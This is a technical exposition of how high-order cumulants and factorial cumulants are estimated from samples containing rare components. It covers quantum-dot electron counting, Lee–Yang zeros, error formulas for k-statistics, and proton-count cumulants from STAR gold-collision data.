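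In their experiment, a voltage drove electrons one at a time through a quantum dot, in from one side and out on the other. A quantum point contact, a narrow channel next to the dot, carried a current that fell whenever an electron sat on the dot and recovered when it left. Each recovery therefore marked one electron that had passed through. The team counted about 670,000 electrons in 770 seconds, or roughly 0.9 per millisecond. They cut the record into windows of equal length, counted the electrons in each window and calculated the cumulants of that count up to order 15. They repeated this for window lengths of up to about 2 milliseconds.

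As the windows grew longer, the high cumulants swung between positive and negative values, with larger and faster swings at higher orders. A model with three rates reproduced all 15 cumulants. Electrons entered the dot at 1.46 kHz and left it at 2.97 kHz, and the detector responded at 40 kHz. The team obtained these rates from the times between jumps in the detector current and did not fit them to the cumulants. They estimated the error bars from the scatter of the cumulants across many records simulated with the same rates. From order 10 on, there were too few electrons for accurate results in windows longer than about 1 millisecond.

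Kambly and colleagues later traced the swings to moving zeros. They showed that the count in a window has the same distribution as a sum of independent 0/1 variables with different probabilities p. Each has zeros at log((1 − p)/p) ± iπ, just like B, and the variable with the largest p matters most in this experiment. From their equations and the measured rates, this p is about 0.35 for windows of 0.5 milliseconds and 0.54 for windows of 1 millisecond. Between these values, the angle φ of the zero grows by 0.24 radians. The argument nφ therefore grows by 3.6 radians at order 15, more than the half turn needed to reverse the cosine's sign, but by less than 1 radian at order 4.

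These probabilities help explain why such high orders were measurable. The variable behind the signal takes the value 1 in about half of the windows. A rare component with ε = 10⁻⁶, by contrast, would appear on average 0.77 times in the record's 770,000 windows of 1 millisecond. Large counts are also very unlikely, because the dot has to empty before another electron can enter, so a handful of well-measured frequencies determine most of the distribution.

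The small counts also explain why the estimates lose accuracy at very high orders. With the fitted rates and an ideal detector, about 2,200 of the 770,000 windows would hold four electrons, about 120 would hold five, and only four or five would hold six. A window with six electrons adds 15 times as much to the 15th moment as one with five. The 15th moment is about 12 million, but the lower moments cancel most of it, leaving a 15th cumulant with a magnitude of only a few thousand. A chance surplus of two or three windows with six electrons can therefore change the estimate considerably.

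### Recovering zeros from measured cumulants

The calculation also works in reverse. If one pair of zeros dominates, then the scaled cumulants cₙ = κₙ/(n − 1)! satisfy

cₙ₊₁ = (2cos φ/r)·cₙ − cₙ₋₁/r².

Four consecutive cumulants give two such equations, which are enough to find r and φ. For a mixture with a Gaussian bulk, the zeros have imaginary part π/Δ and real part log((1 − ε)/ε)/Δ, so they determine both Δ and ε.

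With the exact cumulants of orders 9 to 12 for ε = 0.0033, the equations give zeros at (5.70 ± 3.17i)/Δ, compared with the true (5.71 ± 3.14i)/Δ. This recovers Δ to within 1% and ε to within 6%. Estimates from a sample would be much less reliable at these orders. *Intermittency and dynamical Lee-Yang zeros of open quantum systems*, a 2014 paper on this method, notes that higher cumulants isolate the nearest pair of zeros better but are harder to measure.

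Physicists call such points Lee–Yang zeros, after T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang, who used them in 1952 to explain phase transitions. Brandner, Maisi and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Determination of Dynamical Lee-Yang Zeros*, recovered them from measurements of a small metal island between two superconductors, a system that switches between two phases. Pairs of electrons crossed between the island and the superconductors about 615 times a second in the active phase and not at all in the inactive phase. The island left the inactive phase at a rate of 12 per second and returned to it at 252 per second, so it spent most of its time inactive. A window of a few milliseconds often fell entirely within one phase, so the count of crossings per window is approximately a mixture with an uncommon active component.

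Brandner and colleagues used the fourth to seventh cumulants of the number of crossings, for windows of 1 to 35 milliseconds. As the windows grew longer, the zeros moved towards −0.23 ± 0.15i. (The real part is negative because the paper defines its generating function with a minus sign in the exponent.) From these two points, they predicted the distribution of the number of crossings in 3 seconds, almost a hundred times longer than their longest window. The measured distribution matched the prediction, although crossing rates far from the average were too rare to check.

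The method lost accuracy for windows longer than 35 milliseconds because other zeros had come close to the origin and one pair no longer dominated. *Trajectory phase transitions and dynamical Lee-Yang zeros of the Glauber-Ising chain* (2013) reports the same limitation for a theoretical chain of magnetic spins. *Phase transition properties via partition function zeros* (2025) obtains the leading zeros from four consecutive energy cumulants in simulations of another magnetic model. It also reports that high cumulants are difficult to handle numerically because they tend to either vanish rapidly or diverge.

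The signs of the factorial cumulants are sometimes enough to rule out a sum of independent 0/1 variables. Kambly and Flindt (2013), in *Time-dependent factorial cumulants in interacting nano-scale systems*, give the nth factorial cumulant of any such sum as (−1)ⁿ⁻¹(n − 1)! times the sum of pⁿ over the variables, where p is each variable's probability of being 1. The signs must therefore alternate with the order. If even one sign is wrong, the count is not such a sum, and at least one zero of its generating function is off the real line, where the zero of every 0/1 variable lies.

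*Observation of correlations beyond the single-particle picture in fermionic counting statistics* (Zöllner, Mannel and colleagues, 2026) reports such wrong signs in a quantum dot. A laser could eject an electron with one spin direction, but an electron with the other spin had to flip it first, so the dot alternated between activity and pauses. Each record lasted about 900 seconds and contained between 100,000 and a million events. At magnetic fields of 0.5, 2 and 3.25 tesla, some factorial cumulants of orders 2 to 4 had the wrong sign, as the team's model predicted.

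At 6 tesla the fourth factorial cumulant also changed sign, although the model predicted no violation there. The raw signal showed the dot switching between two states about every 100 milliseconds. The team could not explain the switching and treated the sign change as an artefact. The second state had distorted a high cumulant without any of the correlations the experiment was looking for.

Zeros can also be calculated directly from the whole distribution, without cumulants. Dong, Liu and colleagues did this in *Tracking metastable phases by complex Lee-Yang zeros* (2026) for a mixture of three Gaussian peaks in energy, one for each phase of a material. When the middle peak was too weak for its phase to be stable at any temperature, the line of zeros still split into two branches away from the real axis. As the peak grew, the branching point moved towards the axis and reached it exactly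 when the phase became stable.

That calculation started from a known formula for the three peaks, but a simulation has to estimate the distribution from samples. In *Determination of melting temperature of hexagonal ice using Lee-Yang phase transition theory*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary run crossed between water and ice too rarely for this. They added artificial forces that drove the molecules back and forth between the two phases, then corrected the probabilities for the effect of these forces. With both phases well sampled, the zeros gave a melting temperature of 248.15 K for their model of water, close to the value from earlier simulations that placed ice and water side by side.

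## Why a sample estimate rests on a few rare observations

The error in an estimate of a high cumulant from N readings comes mainly from variation in the number of rare readings in the sample and from the ordinary scatter of the bulk. A higher order can reduce the error from the bulk but not the error from the rare readings.

### What one rare reading adds to the estimate

Take the shifted copy, X = Y + ΔB, and estimate its n-th cumulant with the k-statistic kₙ. Let g₀ be the average of kₙ over all samples that contain no rare reading, and g₁ its average over samples that contain exactly one. When ε is very small, a sample contains one rare reading with probability Nε and almost never contains more. The overall average of kₙ is then

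g₀ + Nε·(g₁ − g₀),

apart from terms in ε². Because the k-statistic is unbiased, this average must equal the true cumulant, κₙ(Y) + ε·Δⁿ, for every small ε. Matching the terms in ε gives

g₁ − g₀ = Δⁿ/N.

One rare reading raises the estimate by Δⁿ/N on average, at every order and for any sample large enough to compute kₙ. Several rare readings raise it nearly in proportion to their number, as long as they are a small part of the sample.

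That number varies from sample to sample. Its mean is Nε and its variance is almost the same, so it gives kₙ a variance of

Nε·(Δⁿ/N)² = ε·Δ²ⁿ/N.

The calculation assumes only that the estimator is unbiased for every value of ε, so a more sophisticated unbiased estimator would have the same variance from this source.

### Scatter from the bulk

A Gaussian bulk's cumulants above the second are zero, but their sample estimates are not exactly zero. In a large sample, each reading x moves the estimate kₙ by about σⁿ·Heₙ(x/σ)/N, which is the cumulant's influence function divided by N. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) points out that, for data scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, cumulants and averages of Hermite polynomials are equal up to order 5 but differ at order 6 and above. At order 6 the difference is 10κ₃², which is negligible for a distribution this close to a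 Gaussian.

The variance of kₙ therefore depends on the average of Heₙ². For σ = 1, multiplying two copies of the Hermite generating function and averaging over Y gives

E[exp(sY − s²/2)·exp(tY − t²/2)] = exp(st).

The coefficient of sⁿtⁿ is E[Heₙ(Y)²]/(n!)² on the left and 1/n! on the right, so E[Heₙ(Y)²] = n!. Each of the N independent readings contributes a variance of n!·σ²ⁿ/N², and together they contribute

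n!·σ²ⁿ/N.

In *Fisher Information With Respect to Cumulants*, Prasad and Menicucci (2008) derived the same expression as a lower bound. They used the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, to show that no unbiased estimator of a Gaussian's n-th cumulant can have a variance below n!·σ²ⁿ/N. The k-statistics approach this bound as N grows. Prasad and Menicucci attribute the steep rise with n to the wings of the distribution, which matter more at higher orders and contain few of the observations in a sample.

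With 1,000 readings and σ = 1, the standard error is about 0.15 at order 4, 0.85 at order 6 and 6.3 at order 8, while the true value is zero at all three orders. In simulations of particle counts, *Effect of limited statistics on higher order cumulants measurement* (2018) found that a sixth cumulant came out negative at some sample sizes, although the simulation included no phase transition that could explain this.

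A wider bulk increases the variance of the estimate, which scales as σ²ⁿ. In a large physical system, the cumulants of a particle number grow in proportion to the volume V. According to *Fluctuations of conserved charges in relativistic heavy ion collisions* (2015), the standard error of the n-th cumulant grows as √(Vⁿ/N). Doubling the volume doubles the fourth cumulant but quadruples its standard error.

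### The two-term formula

Adding the two variances and dividing by the square of the rare component's contribution, ε²Δ²ⁿ, gives the squared relative error:

(relative error)² ≈ n!/(Nε²z²ⁿ) + 1/(Nε).

The first term is the bulk's scatter relative to the signal. It shrinks at higher orders as long as z²ⁿ grows faster than n!, so a higher order can make the rare component stand out more from the bulk. The second term comes from variation in the number of rare readings and does not contain n or z. Raising the order multiplies the signal and this part of the error by the same factor.

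If an experimenter could recognise every rare reading on sight, the natural estimate of ε would be the number of rare readings divided by N, and its squared relative error would also be 1/(Nε). No cumulant of any order gives a smaller error than this count. Only more readings, or a way of sampling that produces rare readings more often (as in the simulations of ice and water), can reduce this minimum error.

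The ratio of the first term to the second is n!/(ε·z²ⁿ). N cancels, so a larger sample reduces both errors without changing which one is larger.

Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this section uses ε = 10⁻⁴, z = 10 and σ = 1. The rare component then contributes 1 to the fourth cumulant. The ratio at order 4 is 24/10⁴ = 0.0024, so nearly all the error comes from variation in the number of rare readings.

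### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every rare reading as if it contributed exactly Δⁿ/N. In the shifted copy, a rare reading is 10 plus ordinary scatter, and the fourth power magnifies that scatter: 9⁴ is 6,561 and 11⁴ is 14,641. The full variance of k₄ includes this effect. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, lists it along with the variances of the first three k-statistics. For large N it is

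N·Var(k₄) ≈ κ₈ + 16κ₆κ₂ + 48κ₅κ₃ + 34κ₄² + 72κ₄κ₂² + 144κ₃²κ₂ + 24κ₂⁴.

In the example, κ₈ accounts for most of the total. It is about 9,870, slightly less than the counting term, ε·Δ⁸ = 10,000. The next term, 16κ₆κ₂, is about 1,610 and comes mostly from the spread among the rare readings. The other five terms add about 180, including 25 from the last, the only term a purely Gaussian sample would have. The total is about 11,670, compared with 10,024 from the two-term formula, which therefore understates the standard error by about 7%.

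At other orders, the spread multiplies the second term of the formula by

1 + n²/z² + n²(n − 1)²/(2z⁴) + …

This factor is 1.17 for n = 4 and z = 10. It grows with n, so a high order has a drawback that the two-term formula omits.

The formula also assumes a Gaussian bulk. In the full expression for N·Var(k₄), an exponential bulk with the same standard deviation contributes 11,520 on its own, compared with 24 for a Gaussian. The experimenter would need 480 times as many readings to reduce the variance from the bulk to the same level.

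An experimenter who knows the mean in advance can avoid some of that scatter. *Ready-to-Use Unbiased Estimators for Multivariate Cumulants* presents an estimator of the third cumulant for data with a known mean of zero. On Gaussian data, its variance is up to 2.5 times smaller than that of the obvious estimator, the average of the cubes. However, this gain comes from reducing the scatter due to the bulk of the data. The paper's variance formulas for k₄ and its known-mean counterpart both begin with κ₈/N, the term that dominates here, so knowing the mean does not reduce that term.

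Finally, when a sample is expected to contain only a few rare observations, the estimates do not scatter symmetrically around the true value, so the standard error is a less useful summary.

### One thousand readings

With N = 1,000, the expected rare count is 0.1. The estimate k₄ depends almost entirely on how many rare readings the sample contains:

| Rare readings | Share of samples | Estimate k₄ |
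|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 ± 0.15 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 10 ± 4 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 20 ± 6 |

The average estimate over all samples is 0.090·10 + 0.005·20, plus a little from samples with three or more rare observations, which comes to 1. The k-statistic is unbiased, but fewer than one sample in a hundred gives an estimate between 0.5 and 1.5. About nine samples in ten give an estimate near zero, and most of the rest give a fourth cumulant about ten times too large.

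The relative error computed from the full variance is 340%. This is more than 20 times the scatter among samples without a rare reading, but smaller than the typical distance from the true value among samples with one, so it describes neither group well. The median estimate is close to zero.

### One hundred thousand readings

With N = 100,000, a sample contains 10 rare readings on average, and each adds about 0.1 to k₄. Only about one sample in 22,000 contains no rare readings. In 73% of samples the count is between 7 and 13, so the estimate is roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The bulk adds a scatter of only 0.015.

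The two-term formula gives a relative error of 32%, and the full variance gives 34%. Estimates now cluster around the true value, so the standard error can be interpreted in the usual way. A relative error of 10% would require about 1.2 million readings, and almost all of the precision would come from the roughly 120 rare ones.

At this offset, raising the order above 4 makes the estimate slightly worse, even though the rare component's contribution rises from 1 at order 4 to 10,000 at order 8. With the spread included, the relative error for 100,000 readings is 34% at orders 3 and 4, 37% at order 6 and 43% at order 8.

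### Error bars from the same data

An experimenter with a single sample has to estimate the variance of k₄ from the same readings used to calculate k₄. One common way is the delta method, which calculates how errors in the sample moments carry over to the cumulant. Luo and Xu (2017) explain in *Search for the QCD Critical Point with Fluctuations of Conserved Quantities* that this method is a large-sample approximation and requires knowing roughly how the underlying statistics are distributed. In practice, that means assuming the sample moments are normally distributed.

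The method works well when no rare component is present. Luo (2014), in *Unified Description of Efficiency Correction and Error Estimation for Moments*, tested it on simulated differences between two Poisson counts. Luo generated 100 samples of a million events for each of seven detector efficiencies and calculated the ratio of the fourth cumulant to the second. On average, 67.3% of the error bars reached the mean value, compared with the expected 68%.

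In the example with 1,000 readings, only about 9% of the error bars include the true value of 1, when 68% should. A sample without a rare reading gives 0 ± 0.15, which puts the true value more than six standard errors away. A sample with one rare reading gives about 10 ± 10, because that reading supplies both the estimate and nearly all of its estimated variance. This interval includes 1 only because it is so wide. A sample with two rare readings gives about 20 ± 14, which misses the true value. Doubling the length of the error bars should raise the share that include the true value to 95%, but it barely changes the 9%.

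The problem is that the error depends on κ₈, and estimating κ₈ requires rare readings even more than estimating κ₄ does. (SciPy gives formulas for the variance of the first four k-statistics, but its function for estimating that variance from data handles only the first two.)

A milder version of the problem persists in larger samples. Suppose a sample of 100,000 contains 5 rare readings instead of the expected 10. The estimate is then about 0.5 ± 0.24, which is two standard errors from the true value. A sample with 15 rare readings gives about 1.5 ± 0.42, which is only 1.2 standard errors from the true value. Both estimates are off by the same amount, but the low one looks more precise.

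In *High cumulants of conserved charges and their statistical uncertainties*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern without any rare component. They simulated five million samples at each of three sizes, again using differences between Poisson counts, and estimated the ratio of fourth to second cumulant and its error for each sample. The estimated errors were too small when the ratio estimate was low and too large when it was high. With 10,000 events per sample, 0.74% of the ratio estimates lay more than three estimated errors from the expected value, compared with about 0.3% for a normal distribution. With a million events per sample, the excess almost disappeared.

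This matters when combining several measurements, because the standard method weights each by the inverse square of its error, which gives low estimates more weight. Chen and colleagues found that such an average needs about 100,000 events in each sample to avoid a noticeable bias, ten times as many as an average weighted by the number of events. With a rare component, the weighted average can miss the whole signal. In the example with 1,000 readings, a sample that gives 0 ± 0.15 receives more than 4,000 times the weight of one that gives 10 ± 10. The weighted average of any number of such samples stays near 0, while the plain average approaches 1.

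### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap estimates the error by simulation instead of the formula. It draws N readings at random from the data, with replacement, and calculates the cumulant of this new sample. It repeats this many times and takes the scatter of the results as the estimated error. The method is attractive for high orders because it does not assume that the cumulant's estimates follow a normal distribution.

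However, the bootstrap assumes that the sample represents the distribution well, and a sample with no rare readings does not. Every resample contains only bulk readings, so the bootstrap gives 0 ± 0.15 again, no matter how many resamples we draw.

If the data contain one rare reading, about 37% of bootstrap resamples omit it, 37% include it once and 26% include it more than once. Their estimates lie near 0, 10, 20 and so on, with a standard deviation of about 10. This spread shows that the result depends on a single reading. But the bootstrap uses the rare share in the data, one in 1,000, when the true share is one in 10,000.

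When a sample contains no rare readings, a more realistic interval for the fourth cumulant requires information from outside the data. If the experimenter knows that a rare component would lie at Δ = 10, then finding none in 1,000 readings rules out, at 95% confidence, any share above about 0.003. The fourth cumulant could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 30. This upper limit grows as Δ⁴, so the cumulant can't be bounded above without a limit on Δ.

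### The ceiling on sample kurtosis

Some samples cannot show the shape of their distribution even in principle. The kurtosis of a sample is m₄/m₂², its fourth central moment divided by its squared variance (subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis). Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews two limits that follow from algebra alone and hold for any N numbers:

|skewness| ≤ (N − 2)/√(N − 1)
kurtosis ≤ N − 2 + 1/(N − 1)

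For large N these bounds are close to √N and N. A sample reaches both when all but one of its values are equal. Moving that value further from the rest does not raise the kurtosis, because the variance grows along with the fourth moment.

Cox gives the example of the lognormal distribution, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian. In its standard form it has a kurtosis of about 114, but the kurtosis of a sample of 50 cannot exceed 48. Across 10,000 simulated samples of that size, the average kurtosis was 11.8. Statisticians have rediscovered such limits on sample statistics several times. Karl Pearson published one for the kurtosis in 1916 and dismissed it as having no practical importance.

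For the distribution with z = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁴ the ceiling is no obstacle, since its kurtosis is only about 4. The ceiling matters when Δ is so large that the rare component also dominates the variance. The variance is then close to ε·Δ² and the fourth central moment close to ε·Δ⁴, so the kurtosis is about

ε·Δ⁴/(ε·Δ²)² = 1/ε.

The kurtosis of a sample of N readings is at most about N. It therefore cannot reach the true value when N is less than 1/ε, that is, when the expected number of rare readings is below 1. For example, Mattner's construction with Δ = 100 has a kurtosis of about 100 million, but a sample of 10,000 readings that included the distant value would have a kurtosis of 9,998. That figure depends only on the sample size and would be the same if the distant value lay at 1,000 or at a million.

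### When a higher order helps

At z = 10, the bulk's scatter is already negligible at order 3. When the rare component is closer to the bulk, this scatter is the larger error, and a higher order can reduce it. With ε still at 10⁻⁴ and z = 3, raising the order from n to n + 1 multiplies the first term of the two-term formula by (n + 1)/z² = (n + 1)/9. The term therefore falls through order 8, stays the same at order 9 and then rises.

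The spread among the rare readings ends the gain much sooner. The table shows how many readings it takes to bring the relative error down to 100%, the point at which the standard error equals the signal:

| Order n | Two-term formula | With spread included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 833,000 | 845,000 |
| 4 | 376,000 | 404,000 |
| 5 | 213,000 | 275,000 |
| 6 | 145,000 | 283,000 |
| 7 | 115,000 | 434,000 |
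| 8 | 104,000 | 881,000 |

Going from order 3 to order 5 reduces the required sample by a factor of three. Order 6 is no better than order 5, and order 8 is slightly worse than order 3. Rare readings fall at 3 ± 1, and at order 8 a reading of 2 contributes 2⁸, or 256, while a reading of 4 contributes 4⁸, or 65,536. The few rare readings at the high end of their component therefore determine the estimate.

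Even at order 5, estimating the cumulant with a relative error of 100% takes about 275,000 readings, 27 times as many as an ideal count. Counting the rare readings would take only 10,000, but the experimenter would have to know which ones were rare. At z = 3 that is impossible, because among 275,000 readings about 14 rare ones lie above 3, along with about 370 from the bulk. The fifth cumulant can extract some information from this mixture without identifying any rare reading, but reducing its relative error to 10% would take 27.5 million readings.

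For offsets below z = 2, moving from order 3 to order 4 increases the bulk's term, so the third cumulant is the best choice among those that vanish for a Gaussian. At z = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, estimating it with a relative error of 100% takes about 600 million readings.

*Mapping the QCD phase diagram with statistics friendly distributions* (Bzdak and Koch, 2018) gives the standard error of the n-th factorial cumulant of a Poisson distribution with mean λ as √(n!·λⁿ/N), the same expression as for a Gaussian with variance λ. Ordinary cumulants have an error at least as large. In the earlier example of a Poisson bulk with mean 100, the rare component contributes 1,000 at its overtaking order of 9. Reducing the standard error to 1,000 would take more than 10¹⁷ readings.

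Bzdak and Koch simulated proton counts with a rare component of 0.33%. Among the factorial cumulants of order 3 and above, the relative error was lowest at order 4 (13%) and reached 91% by order 9.

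## Proton counts in gold collisions: a 0.3 percent component inferred from four cumulants

The 0.33% rare component in those simulations came from a model that Bzdak and colleagues had fitted to the first four cumulants of the number of protons measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The model predicted the fifth and sixth cumulants, which physicists have since measured.

### Why physicists count protons

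When two gold nuclei collide at high energy, their protons and neutrons briefly dissolve into a hot fluid of quarks and gluons, which then cools back into ordinary particles. If the fluid contains nearly equal amounts of matter and antimatter, this change is gradual. Many models predict that with a large surplus of matter it becomes abrupt, like steam condensing. The critical point is where the abrupt transition begins. *Search for the QCD Critical Point in High Energy Nuclear Collisions* (Pandav, Mallick and Mohanty, 2022) reports that predictions of its location vary so widely that the search depends on experiments. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory has looked for it by lowering the collision energy in steps, because lower energies leave a larger surplus of matter.

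Near a critical point, fluctuations become correlated over long distances. The small size and short life of the fluid would limit that distance to 2 or 3 femtometres, not much more than the width of a proton. Higher cumulants depend more strongly on this distance, so they might reveal an effect too weak to see in the variance. The theory concerns baryons, which include protons and neutrons, but the collider's STAR detector cannot identify neutrons, so the STAR team counts protons.

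The team sorts recorded collisions, called events, by centrality, which is how close to head-on the nuclei collide. It estimates centrality from the number of charged particles other than protons and antiprotons. The model of Bzdak and colleagues describes the most central 5% of events at 7.7 GeV (billion electronvolts) per pair of colliding nucleons, the lowest energy in the first phase of the scan.

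### Factorial cumulants

For a count X, the factorial cumulants Cₙ are the derivatives of G(s) = log E[s^X] at s = 1. Substituting s = exp(t) turns G into the ordinary cumulant generating function K(t), so the factorial cumulants are combinations of the ordinary ones:

C₁ = κ₁
C₂ = κ₂ − κ₁
C₃ = κ₃ − 3κ₂ + 2κ₁
C₄ = κ₄ − 6κ₃ + 11κ₂ − 6κ₁

(STAR's papers use the letters the other way round, with κ for the factorial cumulants and C for the ordinary ones.)

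For a Poisson count with mean λ, G(s) = λ(s − 1) is linear in s, so the factorial cumulants are zero from order 2 on. If protons always appear in pairs and the number of pairs is Poisson with mean λ, then G(s) = λ(s² − 1), which gives C₂ = 2λ and zero from order 3 on. The nth ordinary cumulant of the same count is 2ⁿλ, which is nonzero at every order. Physicists therefore read Cₙ as a measure of correlations among n protons that correlations within smaller groups do not explain.

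An imperfect detector also changes factorial cumulants in a simple way. If it registers each proton independently with probability e, then s becomes 1 − e + es, and Cₙ is multiplied by eⁿ. The experimenter can correct for the losses by dividing by eⁿ, but the correction is large at high orders. With e = 0.65, roughly STAR's efficiency in the first phase, it multiplies the sixth factorial cumulant by 13. The effect of an error in e also grows with the order, and a 5% error changes the corrected C₆ by about a third.

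Even without a phase transition, proton counts are not exactly Poisson. The total number of baryons in a collision is fixed, so a proton that lands in the part of the detector used for the count leaves fewer baryons that could also land there. Bzdak and colleagues describe this with a binomial distribution, in which each of B = 350 baryons has a probability p of being a counted proton. Its factorial cumulants are

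Cₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹(n − 1)!·B·pⁿ.

With p = 0.114, the mean is 40 and the next three values are −4.6, 1.0 and −0.4.

### Fitting two classes of collision

STAR's preliminary data gave a mean of about 40 protons, C₂ ≈ −2, C₃ ≈ −10 and C₄ ≈ 170. The binomial distribution comes close to the mean and C₂, but it gives the wrong sign for both C₃ and C₄, and its C₄ is hundreds of times too small in magnitude.

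Bzdak and colleagues therefore attributed C₃ and C₄ to a rare class of events with fewer protons. By the rule ε·Δⁿ, the ratio of the two gives the offset directly:

Δ ≈ C₄/C₃ = 170/(−10) = −17 protons.

The weight ε is then C₃/Δ³, or about 0.002. The full fit, with a binomial bulk and a Poisson rare component, gave ε ≈ 0.0033 and Δ ≈ −14.7. On this fit, about one central event in 300 would come from a distribution with a mean of 25 protons instead of 40.

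Bzdak and colleagues chose the fit's three adjustable parameters, ε, Δ and p, to match the mean, C₃ and C₄, so agreement with those three numbers does not test the model. The model's C₂ of −3.85 is somewhat too negative, but variation in the number of nucleons that take part in a collision would add 2 or 3 to it.

The more demanding predictions lie at orders 5 and 6. The table compares them with a single binomial and with another distribution that Bzdak and colleagues constructed:

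| | Preliminary data | Binomial alone | Two-component model | Alternative distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C₂ | −2 | −4.6 | −3.85 | −2 |
| C₃ | −10 ± 2.5 | 1.0 | −10 | −10 |
| C₄ | 170 ± 45 | −0.4 | 170 | 170 |
| C₅ | not available | 0.2 | −2,645 | −200 |
| C₆ | not available | −0.1 | 40,900 | 4,220 |

The predictions depend heavily on C₄. If its true value were 130 instead of 170, which is within the uncertainty, the fit would give ε = 0.0078, Δ = −10.9 and C₆ ≈ 18,000. A value of 210 would give ε = 0.0017, Δ = −18.4 and C₆ ≈ 77,000. The weight of the rare component is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of four, even if the model is right.

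The model attracted interest because a small system near an abrupt phase transition has a similar distribution. Bzdak and colleagues illustrated this with the van der Waals model, a textbook description of a gas that can condense. Slightly to one side of the transition, most samples of a fixed volume are in the dense phase and a few are in the dilute phase, so the distribution has a large peak and a small bump at low particle number. The 2019 review *Mapping the Phases of Quantum Chromodynamics with Beam Energy Scan* asked whether the growth of C₄ towards low energies could be the first hint of a critical point or an abrupt transition.

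### Another distribution with the same first four values

The alternative distribution in the table starts from a Poisson distribution and adds the smallest corrections that reproduce the four measured values. With u = s − 1, its generating function is exp(40u) multiplied by

1 + C₂u²/2 + C₃u³/6 + (3C₂² + C₄)u⁴/24.

This expression has no term for a second class of events. Taking the logarithm produces terms of order u⁵ and above from products of the lower-order terms. For example, the fifth factorial cumulant is −10·C₂·C₃ = −10·(−2)·(−10) = −200.

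The alternative distribution's cumulants at orders 3 to 6 also alternate in sign, so alternating signs alone would not have established two components. Their magnitudes differ from those in the two-component model by a factor of 13 at order 5 and 10 at order 6. When Bzdak and colleagues forced C₅ and C₆ to be as large as in their own model, the alternative distribution also developed a shoulder at low proton numbers.

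In *The QCD phase diagram and statistics friendly distributions*, Koch, Bzdak and colleagues (2021) extended this comparison to higher orders. An expansion that matches the first six factorial cumulants of the two-component model is already close to the model's distribution, and one that matches eight is almost identical. They also estimated how often a single binomial would produce the predicted pattern of signs at orders 3 to 6 by chance. The pattern appears in about 4% of samples of 150,000 events, but values as large as the predicted ones practically never occur.

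### Ordinary causes of a second class

The two classes of events could have a cause other than two phases of matter. Cumulants depend only on the counts, so anything that lowers the count by about 15 in one event out of 300 has the same effect on them.

The rare component may consist of misclassified events. Glancing collisions produce few protons, so any that were counted as central would form a rare component with fewer protons than the bulk. Since centrality is estimated from the number of other charged particles, such an event would need few protons but many other particles. Bzdak and colleagues found it hard to imagine a physical process that would produce such events, though a fault in the experiment might.

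The detector could also have missed more protons than usual in a small share of events. Losing just over a third of the protons in 0.33% of events would be enough to lower the average count in those events from 40 to 25. Some central events may instead have produced unusually many deuterons, each of which binds a proton to a neutron and so removes it from the count.

Bzdak and colleagues suggested ways to distinguish these causes. If deuterons were responsible, events with few protons should contain more deuterons. If misclassified collisions were responsible, the particles in those events should show strong elliptic flow, an uneven distribution of directions typical of off-centre collisions. They tested the second idea on 30 million events simulated without a phase transition. Elliptic flow was weakest in central events as a whole and strongest in off-centre events with 25 protons. Central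 events with few protons also showed more flow than central events as a whole, so flow would prove misclassification only if it were as strong as in off-centre events with the same number of protons.

Bzdak and Koch argued that experimental faults should also appear at 19.6 GeV, where the data showed no sign of a second component. This makes a permanent detector fault less likely, but the collider ran at each energy separately, so a problem could still have been confined to the 7.7 GeV run.

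STAR did screen its data for such problems. Abdallah, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Cumulants and Correlation Functions of Net-proton, Proton and Antiproton Multiplicity Distributions*, report that the team discarded runs whose average properties differed from the rest by more than three standard deviations. It also removed bad events, most of which came from unstable beams or inaccurate calibration of the main tracking chamber.

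### Why 144,000 events might be enough

Bzdak and Koch argued that the two-component distribution is "statistics friendly", meaning that a fairly small sample is enough to measure its high factorial cumulants. Each of their simulated experiments had 144,393 events, the number STAR had recorded in the most central class. At ε = 0.0033, such a sample contains about 480 rare events. The table gives the predicted factorial cumulants, the ratio of each to the one before, and the relative errors for a perfect detector and for one that registers 65% of the protons:

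| Order n | Predicted Cₙ | Ratio to previous order | Error, perfect detector | Error, 65% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 170 | −17.0 | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | −2,645 | −15.6 | 14% | 31% |
| 6 | 40,900 | −15.5 | 18% | 41% |
| 7 | −615,000 | −15.0 | 26% | 61% |
| 8 | 8.5 million | −13.9 | 42% | 106% |
| 9 | −91 million | −10.7 | 91% | 255% |

The ratios stay near Δ up to order 8. At order 10, where the rule ε·Δⁿ fails for this ε, the ratio is +0.72.

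These errors are consistent with the minimum relative error of 1/√(Nε) for any estimate of the rare component based on N events. With 480 rare events that minimum is 4.6%, and the smallest error in the table, apart from that of C₂, is nearly three times as large. The error for C₂ is only 3.6%, but C₂ comes mostly from the bulk. The rare component contributes only about 0.7 to C₂, and the error relative to that contribution is roughly 19%. The distribution is statistics friendly because the sample contains hundreds of rare events and each one has a large effect at high order. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of rare events would be 0.5, and the same sample would be too small even with a perfect detector and the best choice of order.

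At order 4, with a perfect detector, the bulk and the rare events contribute about equally to the error. At higher orders, most of the error comes from the rare events, whose counts vary by about 5 protons around their mean of 25. Bzdak and Koch found that the scatter of a binomial bulk alone equals about 95% of the total error at order 2 but 20% at order 9.

The errors for a perfect detector are too small for real data. STAR corrects for lost protons after counting, and dividing by eⁿ enlarges the estimate and its error by the same factor. The correction recovers the right value on average but does not restore the lost precision, so the last column is more relevant to the experiment. It gives an error of 27% at order 4, which agrees with the quoted uncertainty of 45 on a value of 170. Bzdak and Koch used the perfect-detector errors in their predictions for corrected data, including 18% instead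 of 41% at order 6.

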